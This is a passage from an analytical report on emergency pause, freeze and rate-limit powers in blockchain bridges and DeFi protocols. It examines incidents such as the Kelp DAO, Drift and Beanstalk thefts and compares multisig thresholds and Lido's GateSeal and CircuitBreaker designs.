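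The gap seems wider than the team describes. A forged Polkadot commitment, one of the attacks in Snowbridge's cap proposal, bypasses Polkadot. None of the seven orders would stop the Gateway from paying out on such a forgery, because five act on BridgeHub, one acts on AssetHub, and the last doesn't affect payouts. The caps are only meant to hold until this halt takes over, so a thief could take up to the full cap again after each lockdown. A check in the Gateway's payout function, like the one in the OP Stack's portal, would close the gap, but it would also delay honest withdrawals in transit.

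### Kelp DAO, 18 April 2026

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have staked, or locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. To make rsETH usable on other chains, Kelp locked tokens in an adapter contract on Ethereum and used the LayerZero messaging system to tell the adapter when to release them. A single verifier, run by the company LayerZero Labs, had to approve each message. On 18 April 2026, attackers fed the verifier false data, and it approved a transfer that nobody had sent from a chain called Unichain.

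The times below come mostly from *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), an online reconstruction of the theft. The time of the pause comes from The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:33:35 | The false approval appears on Ethereum |
| 17:35:35 | The adapter releases 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million |
| 17:37:23 | The attacker begins spreading the tokens over seven wallets |
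| 17:43:47 | One wallet finishes borrowing about 52,440 ether against stolen rsETH |
| 18:21 | Kelp's emergency multisig pauses its core contracts |
| 18:23:11 | Kelp blocks the address that received the stolen tokens |
| 18:26 and 18:28 | Two attempts to collect another 40,000 rsETH fail |
| 19:00 | The lending protocol Aave freezes its rsETH markets |
| 21 April, 03:35 | Arbitrum's Security Council freezes 30,766 ether linked to the attacker |

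The single release cut the adapter's balance from 116,723.5 rsETH to 223.5. Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026) reports a larger starting balance and a 74% loss, but the balances on the blockchain show that the adapter lost almost all its rsETH.

Kelp paused 46 minutes after the release. A pause in a quarter of that time would still have been too late, because the attacker turned a large part of the tokens into borrowed ether within about eight minutes of the release. To save the first sum, Kelp would have had to pause in the two minutes between the false approval and the release, which is too little time for people to notice a single bad message, agree on what it means and collect signatures.

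Software might have paused the adapter in time. Hypernative, which sells monitoring, says its system can compare an approved message with the chain it supposedly came from and pause the adapter before delivery. This is plausible, because the attackers' servers returned false data only to the verifier, and everyone else could see that Unichain had sent nothing. But Hypernative's alert that day came when the release was confirmed, and Kelp would have had to give such software a pause key in advance.

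The halt prevented a second loss. Both failed attempts carried the same message, so the total at stake was about $100 million, or $95 million by BlockSec's estimate. The adapter held enough to pay this because its balance had recovered to about 40,357 rsETH. Most of the recovery came from the attacker bridging stolen tokens to Arbitrum, another chain, which locked them in the adapter again.

The Block credited the general pause with stopping these attempts, but the error message points to the blacklist on the receiving address, which Kelp had imposed about three minutes earlier. Meir Dolev of the security firm Cyvers also credited the blacklist, according to BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits* (2026). The general pause might also have stopped the transfer, since a transaction ends at the first check it fails. Blacklisting one address helps only while the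 thief keeps using it. The general pause had a wider scope, and it also stopped Kelp's deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum, a part of the protocol that Kelp DAO's *Incident Response · April 19, 2026* (2026) described as intact.

OpenZeppelin points out that by the time Kelp blocked further activity, the attacker had already deposited 89,567 rsETH on Aave and borrowed about $190 million against it, so Aave's freeze could only contain the damage. Outside responders from the Security Alliance (SEAL, 2026) began coordinating at 18:34. More than 20 other projects paused their LayerZero bridges as a precaution, including some that required more than one verifier. The Arbitrum council acted 58 hours after the theft and still froze about $74 million, roughly a quarter of the loss, because the attacker had left that money on a chain where the council could move it.

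### Whether Kelp had a cap

Kelp's adapter had no per-transfer or daily limit, according to Hypernative. The release was 327 times the adapter's largest earlier inbound transfer, so that transfer was about 356 rsETH. A daily cap of ten times that amount, about 3,560 rsETH or $9 million, would have allowed any single earlier transfer and limited the first day's loss to about 3% of the actual loss.

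Kelp could have added a rate limit, which LayerZero's documentation describes as an optional extension that the token's issuer builds in and sets for each destination chain. The usual version might not have helped. The code of Rarible's RARI token, published on BaseScan, checks the limit when someone sends tokens to another chain. In the Kelp theft, nobody sent any tokens and the adapter on Ethereum only received a message, so that check would never have run. Kelp needed a limit on releases. Such limits already existed on LayerZero tokens. Seven months before the theft, an audit by Cantina (2025) of a token issued by the lending project Sky covered both inbound and outbound limits.

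Guy Young, a contributor to the stablecoin project Ethena, told other issuers that Ethena's own throttle of $10 million an hour "would have prevented Kelp". It would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. If the throttle applies to releases, a thief could have taken up to $10 million in the 46 minutes before the pause, rather than $292 million.

LayerZero attributes the size of the loss to the single verifier and now refuses to act as the only verifier on any route. A second, independent verifier would probably have stopped the forged message. But a cap also helps when something fails unexpectedly, and a bridge can have both. EtherWorld's *KelpDAO Exits LayerZero After Massive $292M Exploit* reports that Kelp has since moved rsETH to Chainlink's CCIP. CCIP lets Kelp limit inbound transfers too.

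The theft also tests the Snowbridge team's claim that no bridge with caps has suffered a catastrophic drain since adopting them. The team's proposal lists LayerZero's rate limiter among such caps, although it dates from almost six weeks after Kelp, which used LayerZero's token standard, had lost nearly its entire pool. The theft doesn't contradict the claim if the claim covers only bridges that had switched a cap on, since Kelp had not. But then LayerZero as a whole doesn't belong on the list, because each issuer decides whether to set a limit. An attack on a capped bridge in which the thief got no more than the cap would be much stronger evidence than a list of bridges without incidents.

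### How well other halts have worked

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents on blockchains between 2016 and 2026. They excluded 10 economic collapses and 94 other cases, such as scams by a project's own developers, in which no halt could have helped. The remaining 601 incidents caused $9.6 billion in losses. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of them, and Elem and Talmon studied in detail 52 cases with verified timing and outcomes.

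Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses in the eligible group. The paper reports that the losses follow a power law, although its test result (p below 0.001) would normally count against an exact fit. Either way, the losses are so concentrated that most of the value of a pause key comes from stopping a few very large thefts.

The 52 cases fall into three groups according to who could order the halt. Keyholders are a fixed group who act by signing. Councils are also small groups, but they act under a mandate and must report. Votes involve token holders or the wider community.

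| Who ordered the halt | Cases | Typical time from detection to halt | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Councils | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The slowest method has the highest score, but that score is the average of only five cases (100, 73, 100, 66 and 100), which have little in common. One was MakerDAO's response when the stablecoin USDC lost its dollar peg, which was not a theft. In the theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, validators froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen before a vote authorised the return of the frozen money. On Gnosis Chain, too, an earlier freeze held the money that a vote later recovered. In both cases the vote could succeed only because someone faster had already acted. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the score measures recovery more than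 containment. A sixth case with a score of zero would lower the average to 73%.

Selection affects the other two figures as well. The cases were chosen for their good records, and a team that has carried out a successful rescue has more reason to publish a detailed account. The sample excludes the 471 eligible incidents without any intervention, so the figures can't show how much a pause key helps. They also don't show that councils do better than keyholders, because keyholders probably face more of the attacks that are over in minutes.

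The times leave out any delay before the first credible alert. At Ronin that delay was six days. Kelp's 46 minutes are counted from the theft, so they aren't comparable with the 30-minute median. They are better compared with the time at Radiant Capital, a lending protocol that lost about $50 million in October 2024. Its council finished pausing three chains 1 hour and 54 minutes after the theft began.

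Halts of a whole protocol or network had an average success of 40.4% but a median of only 10.0%, so half scored 10% or less, while some did very well. Halts of a single account or function had an average of 43.5% and a median of 25.8%, and they were slightly faster. These results modestly support narrow halts, but they have the same selection problems.

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why so many halts achieve little. It examined 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from 2018 to 2022. In 103 of the attacks (56%), the attacker needed more than one transaction, which gave defenders some time to intervene. In the rest, the theft was complete as soon as it became visible on the blockchain. Defenders had only two minutes in the Kelp attack, which belongs to the first group.

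### Pause powers that expire

In the Balancer theft of November 2025, the team paused the newer pools after an alert from Hypernative. It could not pause the older ones because its power to do so had expired. According to Balancer's post-mortem, $94.8 million was stolen and $45.7 million was recovered or protected.

Other organisations then used their own powers. The board of the Gnosis bridge stopped outflows of several major tokens. Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's addresses on its network within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds there still left by a route the freeze didn't cover. StakeWise, a staking protocol whose tokens were among those stolen, used an emergency multisig to destroy tokens in the attacker's wallet and issue replacements. This recovered $20.7 million, and the team then started a vote to give up that power.

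Balancer had set the expiry dates so that eventually no one could control its pools, which many users want. But a bug can still be there after the pause power expires. Elem and Talmon recommend letting a pause power expire only after a security milestone, such as a formal proof of the code or a long period in which rewards for reporting bugs turn up nothing critical. The proof seems the better condition, because a long period without critical reports can also mean that nobody has found the bug yet.

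### The cost of a pause key

Elem and Talmon's cost model compares different ways of organising a halt. For an arrangement m and possible incidents h, the expected cost over a given period is

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σₕ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

CentralizationCost is the standing cost of having the power to halt, Pr[h] is the probability of the incident, Time is how long the halt takes, and DamageRate is how fast money leaves until then. BlastRate is the disruption from the halt itself. Despite its name, it is counted once, however long the halt lasts, because the authors argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. That may be true of hours, but on a bridge a pause of several weeks is surely worse than one of an hour, and the formula treats them alike.

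For example, suppose a bridge holds $20 million and has a 10% chance of being attacked in a year. A halt causes $0.5 million of disruption. Keyholders take 30 minutes to stop the bridge and cost $0.3 million a year, a council takes 75 minutes and costs $0.1 million a year, and a vote takes three days and costs nothing. One kind of thief drains $200,000 a minute, and another takes everything in one transaction. The formula doesn't limit the damage, so the example caps theft at the $20 million the bridge holds.

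| Who can halt | Expected yearly cost, slow drain | Expected yearly cost, single transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | $0.95 million | $2.35 million |
| Council | $1.65 million | $2.15 million |
| Vote | $2.05 million | $2.05 million |

The bridge loses $6 million in the slow drain before the keyholders stop it, and their speed is easily worth the standing cost. The single transaction takes the full $20 million under every arrangement, so the fastest one, which has the highest standing cost, is the most expensive.

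The results depend heavily on the standing cost, which is hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it by multiplying the protocol's market value by a discount for lost trust and by one minus a sentiment score. The average score across the 271 online posts they analysed was 0.028, which changes the cost by less than 3%, so the estimate depends mostly on the discount, which the designer has to guess. They describe these terms as aids to thinking and don't expect anyone to measure them precisely.

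The comparison between the columns is more robust, because it depends on whether any money is left to save when the halt takes effect. If a cap limited the second thief to $200,000 a minute, the theft would take 100 minutes and the fast key would be worthwhile again.

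## How a halt is abused, blocked or stolen

An attacker can trigger an emergency halt unnecessarily or block one that is needed. Some attackers deceive the system that should raise the alarm, or move their money before a slow halt takes effect. The largest losses have come from emergency powers that can do more than stop a system, because whoever takes over such a power can use it to reach the funds.

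### Halts imposed to do harm

There seems to be no major recorded case of a thief stealing a key that could only pause, and none of the incidents that Elem and Talmon describe involves one. This is weak evidence that such keys are safe, because Elem and Talmon mostly collected thefts and the responses to them, and a hostile pause could easily be mistaken for an outage. The main reason for the lack of cases may be that a thief earns nothing directly by stopping a bridge. To profit, the thief would have to demand a ransom or bet on the price of a token whose holders can't sell.

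Some designs would make a halt easy to steal. In March 2024 the lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a kill switch that needs only one signature. It stops the processing of market transactions within 5 to 15 minutes if a price source fails, while a slower pause needs four signatures. Requiring one signature saves time, but anyone who steals that key can stop the markets.

The rightful holder of a key can also use it in ways that the people affected consider abusive. Elem and Talmon's examples of freezes include about $107 million in WLFI tokens belonging to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. The issuer, World Liberty Financial, put him on a blacklist. Sun objected publicly, but he couldn't sell the tokens while the freeze was in place. The exchange Bybit scanned 166 blockchains and found 16 with active functions for freezing funds, plus 19 that could add them with fairly small changes.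 VeChain, one of the networks it named, disputed the description because its validators enforce a blocklist that the community authorised by vote, and no single administrator can freeze an account.

MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module was a last resort that went further than a pause. It would have closed the whole stablecoin system, unwound users' positions and returned their collateral. Holders of the project's governance token could trigger it by giving up a fixed amount of the token. That deters pranks, but not someone who expects to gain more from the shutdown than the tokens cost. The project, now called Sky, has retired the module, which Elem and Talmon attribute to the risk of malicious triggering and the enormous work of unwinding everything. They found no major protocol that had carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis.

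Someone could also trip an automatic breaker on purpose. A Consensys Diligence reviewer of ERC-7265 worried that a large honest withdrawal could trip the breaker, and an attacker could make the same withdrawal deliberately. It would cost little, since the attacker keeps the money. Under Snowbridge's proposed caps, each trip would lock one token for at most a day, but the rule doesn't prevent another trip the next day. This too is a warning about the design, with no well-known large incident behind it, and few bridges have run a breaker that locks everybody out.

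### Parity's unguarded kill function

One of the most expensive halts on a blockchain may have been an accident. In 2017, hundreds of multisig wallets made by the company Parity Technologies relied on one shared library contract for the code that moved their money. The library had a kill function that only its owner could use, but the developers had never given the library an owner. On 6 November, a user took ownership and triggered the function, which deleted the library. The wallets still held their ether but no longer had the code to send it. In its post-mortem, Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time.

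The user took nothing and claimed to have killed the library by mistake. The owners still lost everything in those wallets, because the kill function left nobody with the authority to undo the halt. A proposal to restore the library by changing Ethereum itself failed to win enough support. An ordinary pause function would have left the code in place, and the owners could have waited for someone to lift the pause.

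### Halts that come too late or not at all

Balancer's power to pause its older pools had expired before the theft of November 2025. According to Rekt News' *Balancer*, the team had frozen every pool it could within about 21 minutes of the first alert, while the attacker went on emptying older pools across nine networks. BlockSec adds that the inability to pause also allowed copycat attacks. The first theft had revealed the weakness, and the older pools were still exposed.

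ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum addresses, nearly lost its emergency power in July 2026. Any four of the eight members of its Security Council can act, but they can only cancel proposals that token holders have approved and that have not yet taken effect. In *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, avsa.eth explained that this authority was due to end on 24 July, after which anyone could switch it off permanently. The proposal argued for renewal because ENS still faced the same danger, with a treasury that was large compared with the number of votes people actually cast.

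Token holders rejected the renewal by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million (Tally, 2026). The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that ENS co-founder Nick Johnson had blocked it. He then proposed a newly elected council, so he evidently didn't object to having one. ENS (2026) announced the new council's approval on 20 July, four days before the old council's power ran out. If the second vote had slipped by a week, the treasury would have been left without a veto, and any attacker could have read the expiry date in the contract beforehand.

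The failed proposal would also have replaced an inactive council member. Suppose, as in the earlier example of five keyholders, that each member has a 20% chance of being out of reach. Eight members then fail to produce four signatures about 1% of the time, or 3.3% if one of them never answers. The real risk at ENS is surely lower, because its members have more than a few minutes to respond, but the relative increase shows why a council needs to replace inactive members.

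A vote to halt or resume a protocol can also fail for lack of a quorum. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs, organisations that token holders run by voting. In 11 of them, the quorum was larger than all the voting power that holders had delegated. If such a DAO can halt or resume its protocol only by a vote, it can do neither until holders delegate more tokens.

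A congested or blocked channel can prevent a halt just as an absent signer can, so Snowbridge's proposed halt retries failed orders. A blocked halt order did not decide the outcome of any incident that Elem and Talmon describe in detail, although Kelp's attackers blocked part of the channel that supplied its verifier with data.

### Beanstalk: an emergency vote that could do anything

Beanstalk was a stablecoin protocol on Ethereum that token holders could change by vote. Its emergency procedure let a proposal with enough support take effect after 24 hours, without waiting for the normal voting period to end. It was meant for urgent repairs but could make any change, including sending users' money to someone else.

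On 17 April 2022 an attacker exploited Beanstalk Farms. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* identifies the emergency function as the route and explains that the votes came from a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker therefore controlled the vote only briefly, but long enough to use the emergency function.

CertiK puts the total loss at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. The protocol's developers, Beanstalk Farms (2022), reported a theft of about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. The larger figure presumably includes those tokens, which lost most of their backing. The developers shut off voting and paused the protocol, but only after the attacker's vote had moved its funds. According to Fortune's *Hackers stole 182 million in crypto* (2022), they also destroyed the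 Beanstalk tokens left in the attacker's contract and offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the money in return for the rest.

The Beanstalk proposal was public throughout the 24-hour wait that should have protected the project, but nobody stopped it. Madhwal and colleagues observe that a delay doesn't prevent a harmful action by itself. Someone has to notice the problem and be able to cancel the action before the delay ends.

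### Drift: a Security Council that could replace the administrator

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Any two of its five Security Council members could appoint a new administrator, add new kinds of collateral, change the source of prices and raise withdrawal limits, all with immediate effect. On 1 April 2026 an attacker used that authority to empty the platform.

Over several weeks, two council members signed transactions whose purpose the attacker had disguised, so the attacker didn't need to steal any member's key, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Signed transactions on Solana normally expire quickly, but these used an optional feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, so the attacker could hold on to them. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which cancelled the signatures collected so far, but the attacker had apparently obtained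 new ones by 30 March. BlockSec suspects that the change may have helped the attacker, since people expect unusual requests for signatures during a handover.

Once in control, the attacker made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral at an invented price. The attacker also relaxed the platform's withdrawal limits and circuit breakers, which would have slowed the theft but were controlled by the same authority the attacker had seized. Thirty-one withdrawals followed in about 12 minutes.

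BlockSec published its analysis two days after the theft, before any full post-mortem. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which Drift described a "rapid takeover" of the council's administrative powers. About a month after BlockSec's analysis, Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) confirmed that the long-lived approvals had been central to the attack. It puts the loss at $295.4 million, while BlockSec counted $285.3 million reaching the attacker's withdrawal account. The difference may be partly due to other users who borrowed and withdrew money during the attack, whom Drift mentions in explaining how it will settle claims.

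Drift's pause took effect at 18:31 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the takeover and more than two hours after the withdrawals had probably finished. It presumably relied on a power that the attacker had not taken. By then it could protect only the remaining assets, which Drift later valued at about $3.8 million, excluding a separate insurance fund.

In the earlier example of five keyholders, requiring two signatures balanced speed and safety well for a pause, because the worst result of a mistake is usually a delay. But Drift used the same threshold for the power to hand over the whole platform. One convincing story can also mislead several signers at once.

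BlockSec argues that a mandatory delay before such changes would have given Drift time to stop the transfer of administrative control. Beanstalk had a delay and still lost its money, but a delay seems more likely to have helped Drift, because these transfers are rare and Drift's team would have known it had not planned one. The team would still have needed someone watching for the transfer and a way to cancel it.

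### Neutron: buying the vote

The developers of Neutron, a smaller blockchain connected to the Cosmos Hub, put it into maintenance mode in June 2026. Neutron's token had become cheap, but applications on the chain still held money. Molly White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on tokens that September and used them to win a vote. The vote gave the buyer control of Astroport and Drop, two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million.

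Neutron halted shortly afterwards, and then the Cosmos Hub's validators halted their network too. The attacker had already moved $1.8 million to Ethereum. The halts saved most of the money, but everyone on the Hub lost service for about 24 hours, including people who used neither application.

The attacker took over ordinary governance rather than a special emergency power, but on many protocols a governance vote also appoints the guardian, changes the limits or lifts a pause. Anyone who can buy the vote can buy those powers too. A vote offers little protection on an abandoned network, because money can remain there after the voters leave.

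Concentrated voting power isn't limited to abandoned networks. Madhwal and colleagues were able to calculate how many delegates were needed to reach a quorum in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them, the largest delegate could do so alone. Winning the vote may require more than a quorum, so that delegate doesn't necessarily control the DAO. But an attacker who persuades or compromises the delegate has overcome much of the protection a public vote is supposed to provide.

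### False data for Kelp's verifier

Kelp's single verifier checked events on the Unichain network by querying RPC nodes, servers that answer questions about a blockchain's state. OpenZeppelin explains that the attackers took over two of these nodes and replaced their software. The altered nodes sent false data only to the verifier and correct data to everyone else, including LayerZero's monitoring services. The attackers also knocked other nodes offline by flooding them with traffic, which left the verifier with only the altered ones.

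This explains why the monitoring raised no alarm before the release. Any check of the nodes' answers would have found them correct. Detecting the deception required comparing the message the verifier had approved with the state of Unichain itself.

The verifier required two of its three signers to approve each message, and two did, according to Hypernative. A signature threshold protects against a stolen key, but it doesn't help if all the signers depend on the same false data. The same weakness would affect a council whose members all consult one dashboard before deciding whether to pause.

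The approved message was also implausible, because it described a transfer of 116,500 rsETH from a network where only about 49 existed. Hypernative recommends comparing transfers with the supply on the source chain, which would have exposed this one without having to judge whether the message was genuine. But the supply figure would have to come from a different source than the verifier's, or the attackers might have falsified it too.

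An attacker could also use false data to trigger a halt, without needing the pause key. Klas's monitoring software can pause a protocol as soon as its records stop matching, so a false copy of those records would make it pause a healthy protocol. Software fast enough to stop a theft in seconds leaves no time for a person to check the data first.

### Freezes that warn their target

Stablecoin issuers such as Tether and Circle can freeze the tokens at a particular address. This is the main way to stop stolen stablecoins once they have left a protocol, but it works only if the holder doesn't move them first.

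AMLBot, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reported in May 2025 that Tether's procedure for freezing addresses gave some owners advance warning. Tether used a multisig, which requires several signers to approve an action, and the first signer's request to freeze an address appeared on the public blockchain before the other signers had confirmed it. In one case, the gap was 44 minutes. AMLBot estimated that owners had moved about $78 million out of reach during such gaps since 2017, $49.6 million of it on Tron and $28.5 million on Ethereum.

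The sum is small compared with what Tether freezes successfully. Elem and Talmon report that in January 2026 it froze $182 million in a single action, in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. But the owners who escape are likely to be those who watch the blockchain most closely, and professional thieves probably watch it closely. Drift's attacker followed the platform closely enough to collect new signatures after the council changed, and struck about a minute after a legitimate test withdrawal.

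A freeze can also be too narrow. Sonic Labs' freeze during the Balancer theft blocked only transfers initiated by the frozen addresses. The thief could still authorise another address to move the money, and got most of it out that way.

After the Drift theft, Circle froze three transfers moving through its own bridge, worth about $3.36 million, roughly 1% of the loss. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT criticised Circle's handling of the stolen stablecoins. Wormhole's Governor had more success, holding two transfers of wrapped bitcoin and ether until late July. Its usual delay is 24 hours, so somebody probably extended it by hand.

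Public delays therefore make some emergency powers safer and others less effective. A one-day wait before Drift's council could replace the administrator would have warned the people defending the money, but when Tether's signers wait 44 minutes to complete a freeze, the delay warns the person holding the money. A single waiting period for every emergency action would therefore be wrong for one of these cases.

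### When a pause key causes only delay

The damage a thief can do depends on which powers the key grants. These powers differ widely between emergency bodies, although many of the bodies have similar names.

| Who holds the power | What they can do | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Curve's Emergency DAO | Stop token rewards and pause a reserve, but not freeze deposits or withdrawals | Interrupt those functions without trapping depositors |
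| ENS Security Council | Cancel approved proposals | Block all changes by vote, probably until its term ends |
| Liqwid's core team | Stop market transactions with one signature | Freeze the markets |
| Story's Security Council | Pause contracts, change administrative keys, schedule upgrades before a full vote | Probably take the funds |
| Drift's Security Council, before the theft | Replace the administrator, change collateral, prices and withdrawal limits | Take the funds, as happened |

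The entry for Story, a blockchain for intellectual property, follows from the powers listed in Story Foundation's *Security Council*. The foundation requires a full report after any emergency action, but that would be too late to stop a thief.

A thief who has found a bug in a bridge and gains the power to resume it can reopen the bridge just after the team closes it, and then continue the theft. That power doesn't let anyone send money by itself. The guardian on Optimism's bridge can both pause and resume withdrawals, so its key is more valuable to such a thief than one that can only pause.

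Even a key that can only pause a protocol can cause permanent losses. Suppose borrowers owe $80 million against collateral worth $100 million, and a thief with the pause key stops liquidations just before the collateral loses 30% of its value, falling to $70 million. If the borrowers then default, the lenders lose $10 million, even though the thief took nothing. If the price had stayed stable during the pause, the lenders might have lost almost nothing.

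The aftermath of the Kelp theft gives some idea of how this affects lenders, although nobody there misused a pause key. As lending protocols froze their rsETH markets and borrowers hurried to close their positions, several of Aave's largest pools ran out of money to pay withdrawals. The pause was only one cause of the shortage, since Aave also faced, by OpenZeppelin's account, between $123 million and $230 million in bad debt. Hypernative reports that borrowing rates rose above 14% a year and that waiting lenders withdrew each repayment within seconds. A delay like this doesn't affect all users equally. Hypernative's own customers, whose software was ready to withdraw at once, got out first, while slower users waited longer.

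The delay at Drift also affected depositors in its insurance fund, which held about $20 million that the attacker had never touched. A month after the pause, they were still waiting for a vote on whether they would get their money back or it would go to other users' claims.

If someone steals a pause key and still has it after the team lifts the halt, they can also impose the halt again. The freeze then lasts until someone revokes the key's power, so the damage depends heavily on who can do that and how long it takes. In Parity's case, nobody could reverse the halt, so all the frozen funds were lost.

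Pause-only keys are still much safer than the alternatives for a bridge, where most users can wait a day for a withdrawal. A lending protocol's pause needs to leave repayments and liquidations running where possible. Otherwise, a thief who steals the key and times the pause perfectly can do about as much damage as by stealing funds.

Narrow powers also limit what rescuers can do. During the Neutron halt, the Cosmos Hub's validators moved about 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker's wallet to a multisig that several validator companies control. In December 2025, after someone created counterfeit tokens on the Flow network, a council there destroyed them and restricted 1,060 accounts, fewer than 0.01% of the total. In both cases, a guardian who could only pause would have kept the money in place but could not have recovered it. The Hub's validators had to coordinate across a whole network to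 move the ATOM, while Drift's attacker needed to mislead only two people.

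## Designs that limit what a stolen or misused pause key can do

Requiring several signatures makes the power to pause harder to steal. Most other safeguards limit the harm if someone steals or misuses that power anyway, by restricting how often, how widely or for how long its holder can stop the system. Each of these restrictions can also hinder a legitimate emergency halt.

### Counting stolen and lost keys

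If a pause needs m of n signatures, a thief with m keys can cause a false halt. The keyholders can no longer pause once they have lost n − m + 1 keys, because only m − 1 are left.

| Signatures needed | Stolen keys that allow a false halt | Lost keys that prevent a needed halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 6 | 5 | 2 |

If pausing a bridge takes one signature out of five, a single stolen key is enough to stop it, but the team can still pause it after losing four keys. If pausing takes three out of five, an attacker needs three stolen keys to stop the bridge, and the team can no longer pause it after losing three. These two thresholds always add up to one more than the number of keys, so raising both takes more keyholders. Under the assumptions of the earlier five-key example, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 cuts the chance of a failed halt from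 5.8% to 3.3% and the chance of a hostile one from 0.008% to 0.0005%.

The figures for hostile halts hold only if thieves must obtain each key separately. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a break-in at a shared supplier exposes three of the five keys. The risk of a hostile pause then rises from 0.008% to about 1% under 3-of-5, and from 9.6% to 10.5% under 1-of-5. Requiring three signatures instead of one now makes a hostile pause about ten times less likely, rather than about a thousand times.

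A thief who steals enough keys can also prevent a halt. The number of signers needed to trigger a pause is usually also enough to replace the keyholders, so a thief with three keys to a three-of-five multisig can lock out the honest signers before starting the theft. It therefore helps if someone outside the multisig can move the pause role to a new one.

The Lido protocol stakes ether for its users and gives them a tradable token in return. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, any three of five signers can disable deposits, withdrawals or both on the Optimism side of the bridge for its wstETH token. For its core contracts, Lido also restricts what the signers can do once they agree.

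### GateSeal, a panic button that works once

Lido's DAO needs several days to pass a vote, which is too slow for an emergency, so it gave a committee a contract called GateSeal that could immediately pause a fixed list of Lido's contracts. Each GateSeal worked only once and expired within a year if unused. The pause could last at most 14 days. It ended automatically because the paused contracts stored a time to resume instead of just whether they were paused. Lido's *GateSeal* concludes that the most a compromised committee could do was stop withdrawals for 14 days, or less if the DAO voted to resume them sooner.

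The DAO later chose 11 days for new seals. Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* calculates this as twice the time governance needs to react, plus one day. Votes had just been extended to five days, with a three-day main phase and a two-day objection phase, so the total was 2 × 5 + 1.

These limits also made a rescue harder. Lido's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker* (2026) points out that using a GateSeal on one contract used it up for every other contract on its list, so it could not have paused them if an attacker had found a second bug that week. Lido also had to deploy and check new seals every year and put them to two votes. It had intended this as an "inconvenience bomb" that would push the DAO towards a permanent solution. No committee had triggered a GateSeal in the three years to April 2026, so nobody had misused one, but there was also no evidence of how well it would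 work in a real emergency.

### How CircuitBreaker pauses a contract

The permanent solution is a single contract called CircuitBreaker, which Lido deployed on 30 April 2026. A committee has to decide to use it, because despite its name it has no automatic trigger. The DAO assigns one committee to each contract that CircuitBreaker can pause, and the same committee can cover several contracts. Token holders approved the move to CircuitBreaker in May by 54.32 million votes to none.

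When a committee orders a pause, CircuitBreaker takes the following steps, as the documentation in Lido's *CircuitBreaker* sets out:

1. It checks that the DAO has assigned this committee to this contract and that the committee has recently proved it is active.
2. It removes the committee's authority over the contract.
3. It orders the contract to pause for a length of time that the DAO has set in advance.
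4. It reads the contract's state, and cancels the whole transaction if the contract doesn't report that it is paused.
5. It renews the committee's proof of activity if the committee still has other contracts to look after.

After a CircuitBreaker committee pauses a contract, it can't pause that contract again until the DAO reassigns it, but it can still pause its other contracts. This fixes the weakness of GateSeal, where a committee lost its power over every contract after one use. But it also lets someone who steals the committee's keys pause one contract, wait, and pause another while the DAO is still voting on the first. With GateSeal, the thief had to pause every contract on the list at once.

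An attacker can also exploit the one-use limit by using a false alarm to make honest signers pause a contract. If the DAO then only waits for the pause to expire, the contract resumes with nobody able to pause it. The DAO can avoid this by reassigning a committee before the contract resumes.

CircuitBreaker can only pause contracts, not resume them. It holds no funds, and Lido can't replace its code. Its administrator is the DAO's own contract, and no one can appoint another, so a thief can't take over by changing the administrator, as one did at Drift. Whoever wins a DAO vote still controls the list of committees, but could do much worse things to Lido than pause it.

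Step 4 reads the contract's status to catch a halt that seems to work but doesn't. If an upgrade has broken the pause function so that calling it has no effect, Ethereum undoes the whole transaction, including step 2, and the committee knows at once that it has to find another way. Without this check, the committee would have used up its only pause and might believe that the contract was safe. However, the check relies on the status the contract reports, so it won't detect a withdrawal function that developers forgot to disable during a pause.

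### The yearly heartbeat

Every committee must send a transaction called a heartbeat at least once a year to keep its authority. If it misses the deadline, it can neither pause anything nor restore its own authority, and the DAO has to assign a committee again. One heartbeat covers all of the committee's contracts. The DAO can set the interval anywhere from 30 days to three years.

The heartbeat replaces GateSeal's fixed expiry date. A committee keeps its pause power without a vote as long as it keeps sending the heartbeat. If the committee is abandoned, the power lapses, so a thief who later finds the old keys can't use them. A capable committee could also lose its power by forgetting to send the heartbeat, and because the deadline is public, an attacker can wait for that to happen.

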